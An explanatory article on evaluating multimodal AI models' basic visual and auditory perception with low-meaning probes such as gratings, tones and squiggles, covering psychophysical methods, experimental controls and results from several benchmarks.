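# Testing multimodal models with unfamiliar, low-meaning images and sounds

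## What these probes are and why evaluators use them

A low-semantic probe tests an AI model's basic seeing or hearing. The evaluator gives the model an image, video or sound with little or no nameable content, such as a grating, a plain shape, a tone or a burst of noise, and asks about one of its physical properties. The models tested are multimodal, which means they are language models that accept pictures or sound as well as text. An omni-modal model accepts text, sound, and images or video. Most tests of such models use photographs, film clips, music and speech, and most of their questions are about what something is or what is happening. Evaluators use probes to find out whether a model that does well on ordinary scenes can also answer attribute questions, which are about pitch, loudness, colour, shape or texture.

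"Low-semantic" and "unfamiliar" often appear together in this literature but describe different properties. A stimulus is low-semantic if it contains little that can be named, and unfamiliar if inputs like it were rare in the model's training data. A photograph of an obscure laboratory instrument may be unfamiliar even though it is full of nameable parts. A plain red square has almost no content but is very common on the web. Evaluators can check for nameable content by inspecting the stimulus, but they mostly presume unfamiliarity because developers of large models seldom publish their training data.

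### Two sample items

One test item shows two computer-drawn square patches of bumpy grey surface under the same slanting light. The bumps in the right-hand patch are three times as high. Which patch is rougher? In another item, a 1,000-hertz tone plays for a second, stops for half a second, and plays again at twice the amplitude, an increase of about 6 decibels (20 × log₁₀ 2). Which tone is louder?

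Most people answer both at once. They can judge roughness by eye as well as by touch, as *Visual effects on tactile texture perception* notes, and they need very little time to sort textures. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), 51 people saw three textures for 200 milliseconds and had to pick the odd one out. The experimenters kept the display that short so that people could not search the image. The odd texture came from a different collection and did not differ only in roughness, so the experiment is better evidence about speed than about roughness.

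The loudness item is easy because its 6-decibel step is large for human hearing. Sensitivity is usually measured by the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference that an observer detects at a set rate. That rate is often 75% correct, which is halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score when there are two possible answers. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for basic hearing in audio models, puts the human JND for loudness at roughly 0.5 to 1 decibel for complex sounds, and lower for pure tones at comfortable levels. The 6-decibel step is therefore at least six times the JND.

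For many properties, the just-noticeable difference (JND) grows in proportion to the starting value. This is Weber's law, ΔI / I = k, where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the JND and k is a constant. Sun and colleagues give a k of about 10–15% for duration, so a listener needs an extra 60 to 90 milliseconds to tell a longer sound from a 600-millisecond one, and about twice that for a 1,200-millisecond one. An evaluator who wants items of equal difficulty across a range should therefore set the differences as ratios.

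Sun and colleagues use loudness differences of at least 2 to 3 decibels, so that nobody can blame a wrong answer on a difference too small to hear. That reasoning holds for people, but a model's just-noticeable difference (JND) may be much larger. A wrong answer at 3 decibels therefore doesn't show whether the model can detect only larger loudness differences or none at all.

Both sample items are comparison tasks, in which the model judges which of two stimuli has more of a property. In a recognition task it judges one stimulus on its own, such as a single tone that it must call loud or soft. People typically find comparison easier and more reliable, so Sun and colleagues use both forms and look for the same advantage in models. Comparison is easier because "loud" needs a standard, which the other tone supplies. Without that second tone, loudness is harder to judge for a sound file than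 for a sound in a room, because the level at the listener's ear depends on the volume setting. A recognition task about loudness therefore tests both whether the model registers the level and whether it draws the line between loud and soft where the evaluator did.

The remaining basic term is chance level, the score that guessing would produce under a given answer format. It is 50% with two options and 25% with four, so the same raw score can mean very different things. Suppose a model gets 55 out of 100. On two-option items, guessing produces an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so 55 is only one standard deviation above chance. On four-option items, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 4.3, so 55 is nearly seven standard deviations above chance. Guessing is very unlikely to explain that second result, but the model may still have found the answers without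 using the ability being tested.

### From signal to answer

Sun and colleagues describe most current audio models as a chain of an encoder, a projector and a language model (the backbone), and image models commonly follow the same plan. The encoder turns the signal into lists of numbers. An image encoder might cut a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide, and produce a list for each square. An audio encoder usually starts from a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and produces a list for each short stretch of time. The projector maps these lists into the input space of the language model, where every word or word fragment is also a list of numbers. The language model then takes the converted signal and the text of the question as one sequence and produces the answer. Some models use several encoders, and some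 convert sound into a fixed set of discrete codes.

For a model to answer the question about the two tones correctly by the intended route, its encoder must preserve the level of each tone, and its projector must pass the levels on in a form the backbone can use. The backbone must then compare them, attach the word "louder" to the greater one, and produce the right letter. Failure at any step can give the same wrong letter. Some information may be lost before the encoder runs. A program that rescales every clip to a standard level discards absolute loudness (though not the difference between two tones in one clip), and one that shrinks an image can smooth away the grain of a texture.

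Training gives these parts much more practice at naming things than at judging magnitudes such as coarseness or loudness, unless developers add data for magnitudes. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a task such as matching pictures with captions or transcribing speech. They then train the projector, and often the backbone, on captions and question-answer pairs. At each step the model predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which reinforces only what helps to predict the text. For a beach photograph with the caption "a dog chasing a ball", features that tell a dog from a goat reduce the error a good deal, while features that record how coarse the sand is hardly matter. Loudness helps even less in predicting a speech transcript, because the words are the same whether the speaker murmurs or shouts.

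Attribute words can differ enormously in how often they appear in training text. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on an infant's visual experience with web-trained ones. In the text examined for the study, the tested colour words were frequent, "smooth" was very rare, and "rough" and "bumpy" did not occur. Web-scale text certainly contains "rough", but the word often describes seas, nights or estimates rather than textures. The infant-scale count does not give the proportions for a large commercial model.

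Lack of practice also does not prove that the information is missing. To test whether an encoder's output contains a given property, researchers freeze the encoder and train a small classifier to recover that property from the output. Researchers call this a linear probe, but "encoder readout" is clearer where "probe" already means the test itself.

### Why take the content away

A correct answer about an image does not show how the model reached it. Suppose an evaluator shows a model a photograph of a gravel drive next to a glass table top and asks which surface is rougher. If the model answers "the gravel", it may have compared the surfaces in the photograph, or it may have recognised them and relied on what it learned about gravel and glass from text. If the question names the two materials, the model could have answered without the photograph. And if the first option is correct in 60%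 of the items, a model that tends to choose the first option will score higher for that reason too.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such routes shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In their smallest example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same regularities could not have shown which rule the network used,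 however many pictures it contained.

Larger systems have done the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. They also cite models that answered questions about a film without access to it. They advise evaluators not to credit a model with a high-level ability as long as a shortcut would explain the result.

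If several rules fit the familiar items, an evaluator needs items on which those rules give different answers. Low-semantic stimuli can serve this purpose. Two patches of computed bumps, for example, have no names, so a model cannot recall what such things are usually like, and the question "which patch is rougher?" contains no hint of the answer. With object recognition and general knowledge ruled out, a score well above chance has far fewer explanations, and measurement of the surface becomes a much more plausible one.

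Low-meaning stimuli can still contain shortcuts, however. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, despite their crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. (The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the source confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better used as a warning than as data.) A digital probe has the same problem if its rough patches are also darker on average, or if the louder tone comes second in 70 items out of 100. Removing the content stops a model from relying on names and knowledge, but it doesn't remove regularities that the evaluator has built in by accident.

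A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. When the evaluator moves from the gravel to the computed patches, the stimulus changes and probably becomes less familiar, and the type of question and the answer format often change too. Any of these changes could lower the score, and so could a fault in the encoder, the projector or the backbone. A model may also register texture and still score low. Image classifiers are known to rely heavily on texture, and Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Those networks used texture to name an animal, but nothing in their training required them to rank textures by roughness.

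This is also why the attribute question matters as much as the stimulus. Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test on data unlike the training data: a clear shift in the data, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for most current models. Their example of a test without a solution is white noise given to a network trained on natural images. There is no right answer to what the noise shows, but anybody can compute from the file which of two noise bursts is louder. Requiring that models struggle makes sense as a way to direct limited effort, but a suite assembled on that principle over-represents failures, so its average score is weak evidence of how often models fail at simple perception in general.

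### Where the approach comes from

The method is much older than the models. In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber measured the smallest differences that people could detect, and in 1860 Gustav Fechner named the field psychophysics and gave it many of its classical techniques. A psychophysicist varies one physical property of a simple stimulus, such as the intensity of a tone, holds the rest as steady as possible, and records how the answers change. The procedure is easy to apply to a machine because it requires only a controlled stimulus and a response, not an account of what the observer experiences.

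Researchers are now applying methods from the psychology of perception to models in some detail. Stanley Smith Stevens, a twentieth-century psychologist, used magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers to stimuli in proportion to their strength. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) applies this technique to an OpenAI model. The model first gives a number to a reference picture, which may be a dot texture, a line texture or a single coloured square, and then rates further pictures against it. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tests judgements of surface slant using every combination of 10 slants, 10 fields of view and 2 directions of curvature, which gives 200 conditions, each with a freshly randomised texture. The experimenters asked each question ten times because a language model's answer can vary from run to run, just as a person's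 does from trial to trial.

Machine-learning researchers had already been asking low-level questions, mostly for other purposes. In *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) define low-level perception as detecting basic visual attributes, such as colour and lighting, and distortions, such as blur and noise, without reasoning or outside knowledge. They list guiding cameras and improving image quality among its uses. Their definition limits what the model is asked but not what the image shows, so a question about blur in a photograph of a street qualifies even though the image has a meaningful subject.

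*AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for omni-modal models presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also restricts the stimulus. Its "primitive sensation" stage uses input intended to be unfamiliar and low in meaning to test whether models can detect variations in colour, volume, texture or geometry that people find trivially easy to detect. The paper describes the aim as distinguishing human-like perception from mere pattern fitting, but a network that measures loudness perfectly has also fitted a pattern. It is clearer to distinguish an intended rule from a shortcut. To keep the material unfamiliar, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made all of it offline, without real-world recordings or pictures. No model can have been trained on those particular files, which guards against memorised answers. Models may still have been trained on many similar files, since plain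 shapes and synthetic tones are not rare on the web.

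## Deciding what a probe should show, and the controls it needs

All 28 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower on the low-semantic stage of AVI-Bench than on its reasoning stage. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped from 69.1% to 36.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to input that differs from the usual training data, but the comparison does not isolate that effect because the questions and answer formats change along with the stimuli. The reasoning tasks use ordinary clips and ask about the objects, events and sounds in them. Some of these tasks offer only the options yes, no and not sure, whereas many of the low-semantic items have four, six or eight options.

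### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

Evaluators who call a probe unfamiliar may mean that its content is rare in training data, that it contains nothing nameable, or that models get little practice with questions about physical attributes. The third can be true without the other two. For example, "Which of these two barks is louder?" is an unusual question about a very common sound.

A low score is compatible with all three causes, and each calls for a different remedy. If the model fails because the inputs are rare, developers can add more varied images and sounds. If it fails because the inputs have no names, more captioned pictures will probably help little, because captions supply names and the model needs practice comparing things directly. If it fails because of the kind of question, developers can write attribute questions about photographs and recordings they already have.

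*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to varying only the nameable content. A model sees a reference shape in one picture and has to pick out the same shape among four in a second picture, so guessing gives 25%. Some items use common shapes such as stars and circles, and others use "squiggles", smooth curves that a program draws through randomly placed points. The question stayed the same, but Qwen3VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, matched 99.7% of the common shapes and only 57.1% of the squiggles.

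But squiggles are also rarer than stars and harder to tell apart. When the experimenters matched shapes by comparing the model's internal features instead of using its written answers, they got 100% right for common shapes and 86.1% for squiggles, so part of the gap probably comes from visual difficulty. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3VL-2B, on single pictures to call each squiggle by an arbitrary name. Its matching score rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects.

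This is good evidence that names help, but the training also showed the model every squiggle repeatedly, so the shapes became familiar as the model learned their names. Exposure can't explain why one set of names worked better than another, but the ranking differed in Google's Gemma3-4B, where random strings did best (65.1%) and human names worst (41.0%). A cleaner control would train a second copy of the model on the same squiggles with a task that supplies no names, such as reporting their colour.

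### A control with three conditions

An evaluator can separate the effect of the question from the effect of the stimulus by running three conditions. In an invented example, a model scores 85% on questions about the meaning of familiar stimuli, such as which animal is in a photograph. It scores 60% on an attribute question about familiar stimuli, such as which of two photographed surfaces is rougher, and 55% on the same question about low-semantic stimuli, such as two patches of computed bumps. Of the 30-point gap between the first and third conditions, 25 points come from the kind of question and 5 from the stimulus. Without the second condition, the evaluator might have attributed all 30 points to the stimulus.

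The subtraction is valid only if nothing else changes. The wording and the number of options must stay the same, and the ratio of roughness between the two surfaces must be the same in the photographs as in the computed patches. The photographs must also not give the answer away, because that inflates the 60% and makes the stimulus look more important than it is. Gravel next to glass would give it away, so two photographs of gravel would be safer. Sound is easier because an evaluator can change the loudness of an ordinary recording by a known amount, much as Sun and colleagues do in SonicBench.

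The importance of the 5-point difference depends on the chance level. To correct for guessing, an evaluator can compute (score − chance) / (100 − chance). With two options, the invented scores of 85%, 60% and 55% become 70%, 20% and 10%. The change of stimulus still accounts for a small part of the whole gap, but it halves the remaining corrected score, from 20% to 10%. With four options, the corrected scores are 80%, 47% and 40%, and the same change looks minor.

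A probe also needs enough items to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 500 items in each condition, the 25-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. An evaluator needs about 1,500 items per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are enough if every familiar item has a closely matched low-semantic partner and the model tends to get both right or both wrong.

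The design has no fourth cell, because a question about meaning has no right answer when the stimulus has no meaning. The evaluator therefore can't check whether changing the question would also lower the score by 25 points with low-semantic stimuli. The 5-point difference also still combines the effects of rarity and the lack of nameable content. To separate them, the evaluator can add a condition that asks the same attribute question about stimuli that are low-semantic but common, such as plain coloured squares. If the model scored 59% there (also an invented figure), 1 point would be attributed to the missing content and 4 to rarity. This requires some evidence of which stimuli are common.

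### Showing that a stimulus is rare

When a model's training data are closed, evaluators can start by searching open collections, where plain shapes are common. *FineVision* (2025), an open mix of training data for vision-language models, includes 70,000 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with about 700,000 question-and-answer turns. *VisOnlyQA* (2024), a test of geometric perception, draws some of its figures from existing datasets of geometry problems, which contain many textbook-style triangles and circles. For sound, *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders* (2017) introduced a dataset of 306,043 isolated four-second notes from 1,006 instruments, covering every pitch of a standard digital piano keyboard. A developer who trains on any of these is using material that an evaluator might presume to be unfamiliar to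 the model.

Other simple sounds do look rare. Google's AudioSet has 2,084,320 labelled ten-second clips from YouTube, and Google lists 1,011,305 of them as containing music. Its *Chirp tone* page, for tones that glide up or down in frequency, lists 231, or roughly one clip in 9,000. That count is unreliable, because only two of nine clips checked at random contained a chirp, and a search by label may miss glides in clips with labels such as "siren".

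Procedural generation, in which a program draws each stimulus afresh, ensures that the model hasn't memorised the file, but the stimulus may still contain common shapes or tones. It is more useful for starting with a common stimulus and changing it in measured steps. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3VL-2B to match squiggles with 30 anchor points, then changed the number of points. The model got 100% with 20 points, 93.0% with 40 and 61.4% with 100. Twenty and 40 are equally far from 30, yet accuracy fell only when points were added, so difficulty explains the pattern better than distance from the training data does. An evaluator should therefore vary the stimulus in both directions.

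Distance can also be measured in the features of an encoder. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built a set of strangely distorted photographs for models trained on LAION, a huge public collection of web images. They were replacing an older set, ImageNet-C, because its blur, noise and compression faults are by now common in web images. To compare the sets they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its encoder features. The distance is

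‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The new set came out at about 70 from LAION and the old one at about 40.

This measure works better for distorted photographs than for plain shapes, because it compares whole collections. A set of red squares would lie far from the average web image even if the web contained millions of red squares. It makes more sense to find the nearest neighbour of each test item. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) did this for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and found that accuracy was higher when test images were more similar to their nearest neighbours in LAION. The correlation was strong, but it was between averages over groups of images, which usually correlate more strongly than results for single images. Both methods depend on the encoder, and an encoder that ignores grain will place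 a rough patch and a smooth patch close together.

Li and colleagues also treat low accuracy as a sign that a dataset is unlike the training data. That may be reasonable when accuracy is one clue among several, but it would be circular in a probe, where unfamiliarity is supposed to explain the low accuracy.

The most direct test is to remove the suspect material from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on up to 57 million natural photographs, leaving out stylised images such as drawings. The resulting models did much worse on stylised images than versions trained on equally large sets that included them, so CLIP's apparent ability to generalise had come largely from seeing such images in training. Only the developer can repeat this test with a closed commercial model, so other evaluators can usually only presume that material is unfamiliar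 to it, and they should say so.

### Choosing what to measure

Most probes measure accuracy on differences that people find easy. This takes little effort and is enough to show whether a model can do a task at all, but it doesn't explain a middling score. For example, two models could both get 70% on two-option loudness items with a 6-decibel difference. One registers loudness coarsely, and gets 98% when the difference is 20 decibels. The other registers loudness perfectly but ignores the sound and guesses on 60% of items, so it gets 70% whatever the difference (40 + 60 × 0.5).

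Measuring the smallest detectable difference separates the two. The evaluator presents many step sizes and fits a curve to the results:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here P(x) is the proportion correct at step size x, γ is chance level, λ is the rate of errors that persist however large the step, and F rises from 0 to 1. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the step size at which the curve crosses 75%. The coarse model has a large JND. The model that often guesses never reaches 75%, so it has no JND, even though it registers loudness perfectly. An evaluator should therefore check how high the curve rises before concluding that a model is insensitive.

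A probe can instead test whether a model makes errors on the same items as people. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency, κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of items and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. In the *LAION-C* experiment, 19 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories over 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, so high accuracy evidently doesn't require human-like errors.

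Easy items are useless for testing whether a model shares people's errors, because people who get 98 out of 100 right make only two. Li and colleagues set each distortion at five strengths, from one that barely affected performance to one that made the task nearly impossible. Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends on the claim. A claim that a model perceives texture as people do needs evidence about errors, but accuracy and a just-noticeable difference (JND) are enough if the machine only has to sort rough parts from smooth ones.

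### Distorting familiar material instead

An older way to test perception on unusual input is to distort ordinary material. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, using video clips of 50 human actions (Kinetics50) and 309 kinds of sound event (VGGSound). They applied 15 distortions to the pictures, including noise, blur, fog and compression, and six to the sound, including traffic, crowds and thunder. They tested two multimodal models, VideoLLaMA 2 and VITA 1.5, with and without extra training on the clips. They compared these with CAV-MAE, a much smaller conventional classifier trained on the same categories. The models had to name the event.

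Distorting the pictures lowered scores sharply. On the action clips, VideoLLaMA 2 without extra training fell from 73.2% to an average of 39.5%. The classifier fell from 82.3% to 59.9%, so the distorted clips evidently still held enough information to identify most of the actions. When the sound was distorted instead, VideoLLaMA 2's score rose slightly, to 75.2%. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the model could identify only 14.3% of these clips from sound alone, so distorting the sound could do little to lower its score. They conclude that such models rely too heavily on vision. On the sound-event clips, where sound matters more, the same model fell from 59.3% to 49.1% when the sound was distorted, the same score it got with no sound at all.

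Distortion tests degrade the signal but keep nameable content and a question about meaning, so a model can still guess "dribbling basketball" from a smear that resembles a court. Low-semantic probes instead present a clean signal without that content. Distortion may also destroy the information needed to answer, so Li and colleagues checked for this by training a model on their distortions. Its accuracy on photographs rebuilt as mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, so much of the information was still there. Distortion tests are better for predicting how well a camera system will work in fog, but they reveal little about whether a model can judge how coarse a surface is, because none of their questions are about coarseness.

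### Two readings of a low score

If a model does badly on a well-made probe, one possible explanation is that its perception does not transfer. Features learned for naming things may track roughness or loudness only when these occur with familiar objects, leaving the model with no general measure of either. The CLIP experiments support this explanation, since an apparently general skill shrank when the training data excluded the relevant images.

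The alternative explanation is that the model perceives the difference adequately but fails at a later step. It may rarely have had to report such differences, or it may misinterpret the question, get the answer format wrong, or convert the image into words too imprecise for the task. Shahgir and colleagues argue for the last explanation. They found that asking Qwen3VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its score on squiggles by 19.4 points, apparently because it invented verbal descriptions and then relied on them.

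The two readings lead to different predictions:

| What the evaluator changes | If perception does not transfer | If the question, format or answering stage fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to low-semantic stimuli, same attribute question | Large drop | Low scores on both |
| Distance from common stimuli, at equal difficulty | Steady decline | Little change |
| Wording or answer format | Little change | Large change |
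| Brief practice on one family of stimuli | Gains stay within that family | Gains carry over to other families |
| Readout trained on familiar stimuli, then tried on low-semantic ones | Fails | Succeeds |

The existing evidence supports the second reading fairly well. Sun and colleagues found that models scored near chance on attribute questions about edited everyday recordings, although encoder readouts reached 60% or more. That is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, so it shows that some information is present but not that perception is adequate. The training results of Shahgir and colleagues are more persuasive. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures, Gemma3-4B improved from 31.9% to 99.3% on moderately complex mazes, which that training did not include. The training may have improved the model's vision as well as its answers, but 1,000 examples are very few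 for building a new visual ability.

Not every model fails on low-meaning input. In *PitchBench* (2026), Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named single pitches with 91.6% accuracy, which most people could not do without a reference note. Other models gave the same few pitches whatever note was played. A model may do this because it cannot register pitch, or because it registers pitch but cannot report it.

Both faults can occur in the same model. When Shahgir and colleagues replaced common shapes with squiggles, the accuracy of matching based on Qwen3VL-2B's internal features fell from 100% to 74.2%, while the model's best written score fell from 97.3% to 29.0%. The squiggles were harder to distinguish in the internal features, but accuracy fell much further in the written answers.

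## Making visual stimuli and what they have shown

Besides squiggles, evaluators use programs to draw gratings, filtered noise, plain shapes, crowded displays with a hidden target, and videos of moving dots in which a picture is visible only during the motion. They usually know the correct answer from the numbers they gave the program, so they don't have to label the pictures by hand. For example, if the program drew seven circles, the answer to "how many circles?" is seven.

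### Gratings and filtered noise

A grating is a row of soft-edged light and dark stripes. Its brightness at horizontal position x is

L(x) = L₀ × (1 + c sin(2πfx))

Here L₀ is the average brightness and f is the number of cycles (one light and one dark stripe) per unit of width. The contrast c runs from 0 for a blank grey card to 1 for stripes that reach full black. An evaluator can ask whether there is a pattern, which of two gratings is finer, or which way the stripes tilt. The average brightness should stay fixed so that the model can't use it to infer the answer.

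Filtered noise gives the same control over coarseness without the regularity. The program gives every pixel a random brightness, uses a Fourier transform to break the image into a sum of gratings, and keeps only those within a narrow band of frequencies. A low band leaves large, soft blotches, and a high band leaves fine grain. A new random seed produces a different picture with the same coarseness and contrast, so the evaluator can average results over many pictures to reduce the effect of any one picture's chance features.

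Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used this band-pass noise to find the faintest pattern that a model reports. Each picture was 256 by 256 pixels and represented 4 by 4 degrees of a person's field of view, roughly two thumb-widths at arm's length. At 64 pixels per degree, the finest possible pattern has 32 cycles per degree, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Average brightness stayed constant, and contrast took 160 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.8.

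A model has no viewing distance, so the figure of 64 pixels per degree is a convention. People are most sensitive at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree, which here means 16 to 24 cycles across the picture. If the experimenters had assumed 32 pixels per degree, those 16 to 24 cycles would have counted as 2 to 3 cycles per degree, and every model's results would have shifted relative to the human results. The convention doesn't affect comparisons between models that receive the picture at the same size.

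### Measuring a threshold

For each picture the experimenters asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" They then worked out the share of yes answers at each contrast, using 10 different noise pictures for each wording of the question. A curve fitted to such shares is a psychometric function, which gives the probability of a particular answer at each strength of the stimulus. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve, a common choice in psychophysics:

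P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

P(c) is the probability that the model outputs "yes" at contrast c, α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply it rises. The threshold is the contrast at which the model outputs "yes" half the time, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

Suppose that the best fit for one model at one coarseness is α = 0.04 and β = 2 (both invented). The curve then predicts a yes for 22% of pictures at a contrast of 0.02, 63% at 0.04 and 98% at 0.08. Setting P(c) to 0.5 and solving for c gives

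c = α (ln 2)^(1/β) = 0.04 × √0.693 ≈ 0.033

so the sensitivity is about 30. Repeating this at each coarseness produces the contrast sensitivity function, a curve of sensitivity against frequency. The method needs a lot of answers. With 160 contrasts, 25 wordings and 10 pictures for each combination, every model had to answer 40,000 questions at each frequency.

This formula does not account for a model that says yes to a blank picture. Suppose the invented model detects the pattern as before, but also says yes to 20% of the pictures in which it detects nothing. Its curve now crosses 50% at a contrast of about 0.027, and its measured sensitivity rises from 30 to 36, although it is no better at detecting the pattern. An evaluator can avoid this by showing a blank picture and a patterned one together, asking which has the pattern, and defining the threshold as the contrast at which the model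 is correct 75% of the time.

The image file also limits how faint a pattern can be, because an ordinary file has only 256 levels of grey. If brightness is proportional to the pixel value, the lowest non-zero contrast (about 0.005) changes a mid-grey pixel by less than one level, so rounding may erase the pattern or exaggerate it. An evaluator should measure the contrast in the saved file before giving it to a model.

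The main experiment covered eight open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL, LLaVA and Magma families. None matched the human curve in both shape and height. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 0.31. LLaVA-1.5 came closest in height, with a root-mean-square error of 109.8. Four other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had errors between 130.6 and 131.6. A model with almost no sensitivity would miss the human curve by nearly its full height, so such similar errors suggest that all four were far less sensitive than people. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's curve therefore had about the right shape but only a fraction of the human height.

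The wording of the question changed the results considerably. Its 25 versions replaced "pattern" with words such as "structure", "motif" or "noise", added adjectives such as "visible", or changed the word order. Answers from the InternVL2.5 models varied most, and those from LLaVA-1.5 varied least. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a person looking at filtered noise might well say yes to "Is there a noise on the image?" and no to "Is there a design on the image?" The versions that change only the adjective or the word order are a fairer test of stability. Stable answers can still be wrong, as when a model says yes to every question.

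The thresholds do seem to reflect something the models use. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed one band of frequencies at a time from ordinary photographs, and two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy at naming objects when the missing band was the one they were most sensitive to. Adding noise in that band also reduced accuracy the most. The experimenters kept the total change to the pixels equal across bands, so heavier distortion alone doesn't explain the pattern, but they show it for only two of the eight models.

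### Shapes, lines and dots

An evaluator can vary the number, size, spacing, colour, overlap and rotation of drawn shapes while keeping the background and drawing style the same. The correct answers follow from geometry. For example, two circles of radius r overlap if their centres are less than 2r apart, and a program can calculate where two lines cross.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested models with BlindTest, a set of seven tasks loosely modelled on eye examinations. For one task they drew 768 pictures of two equal circles, which ranged from overlapping by 25% of their diameter to being 50% of a diameter apart. They also varied the size and arrangement of the circles and the size of the image. In other tasks the models counted line crossings, overlapping circles or the rows of a grid, or named the letter inside a red ring. Four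 leading models of the time averaged 58.07% accuracy, compared with 24% for chance. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The paper lists 100% for people, but this score was expected rather than measured.

The title overstates this result. The models averaged 86.7% on the two circles, where guessing gives 50%, and most did much better across the tasks when the shapes were further apart, in some cases reaching nearly 100%. The experiment therefore shows that the models have difficulty with shapes that touch, overlap or nearly touch, which is a much narrower problem than blindness. Claude 3 Sonnet also counted overlapping pentagons correctly in only 1.87% of cases. There were always between five and nine pentagons, so guessing randomly within that range would have been right 20% of the time. Not seeing the shapes can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model must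 have made some systematic error, such as giving numbers outside the range.

BlindTest is still in use, and *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) includes four of its tasks. The 2024 scores are history, however, because some newer models do far better on similar material. The clearest evidence comes from Percept-V, a larger suite that Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Percept-V Challenge*. It has 30 task types, each with 20 levels of difficulty and 10 pictures per level, which makes 6,000 pictures. Difficulty usually means the number of objects, the size of a grid or the number of steps, and the wording stays the same within a task. These scores, in per cent, are for two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma-4-31B, the best of the eight models in the revised 2026 results:

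| Percept-V task | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circles | 57.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Locating circles by colour | 11.5 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Solving mazes | 27.0 | 43.0 | 53.5 |
| Sorting lines | 22.0 | 26.5 | 40.5 |
| Identifying layered shapes | 11.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Listing the colours present | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| All 30 tasks | 31.65 | 55.22 | 66.92 |

Sixteen college students answered a random sample of the questions and beat the best model on the same items by more than 26 points. The students scored 90% on the colour-listing task, compared with 6.67% for the best models. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models confuse similar colours such as turquoise and blue, even though the picture includes labelled swatches.

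They also found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of objects increased, but some of that fall comes from requiring the whole list to be right. A model that identifies each colour correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get a whole list of five right 59% of the time, a list of ten 35% and a list of twenty 12%. Reporting the share of individual objects that a model gets right would separate this effect from a real effect of crowding.

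Format errors also lowered some scores. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, which came last with 6.43%, broke the required format in about 60% of the tasks that asked for a set or a fixed number of values, so its score is a poor measure of its vision. Rewording the questions made little difference to the two models checked, unlike in the contrast study. This may be because most Percept-V items show clearly visible objects, whereas a threshold measurement uses barely detectable patterns, where a small change in a model's tendency to say yes can change many answers.

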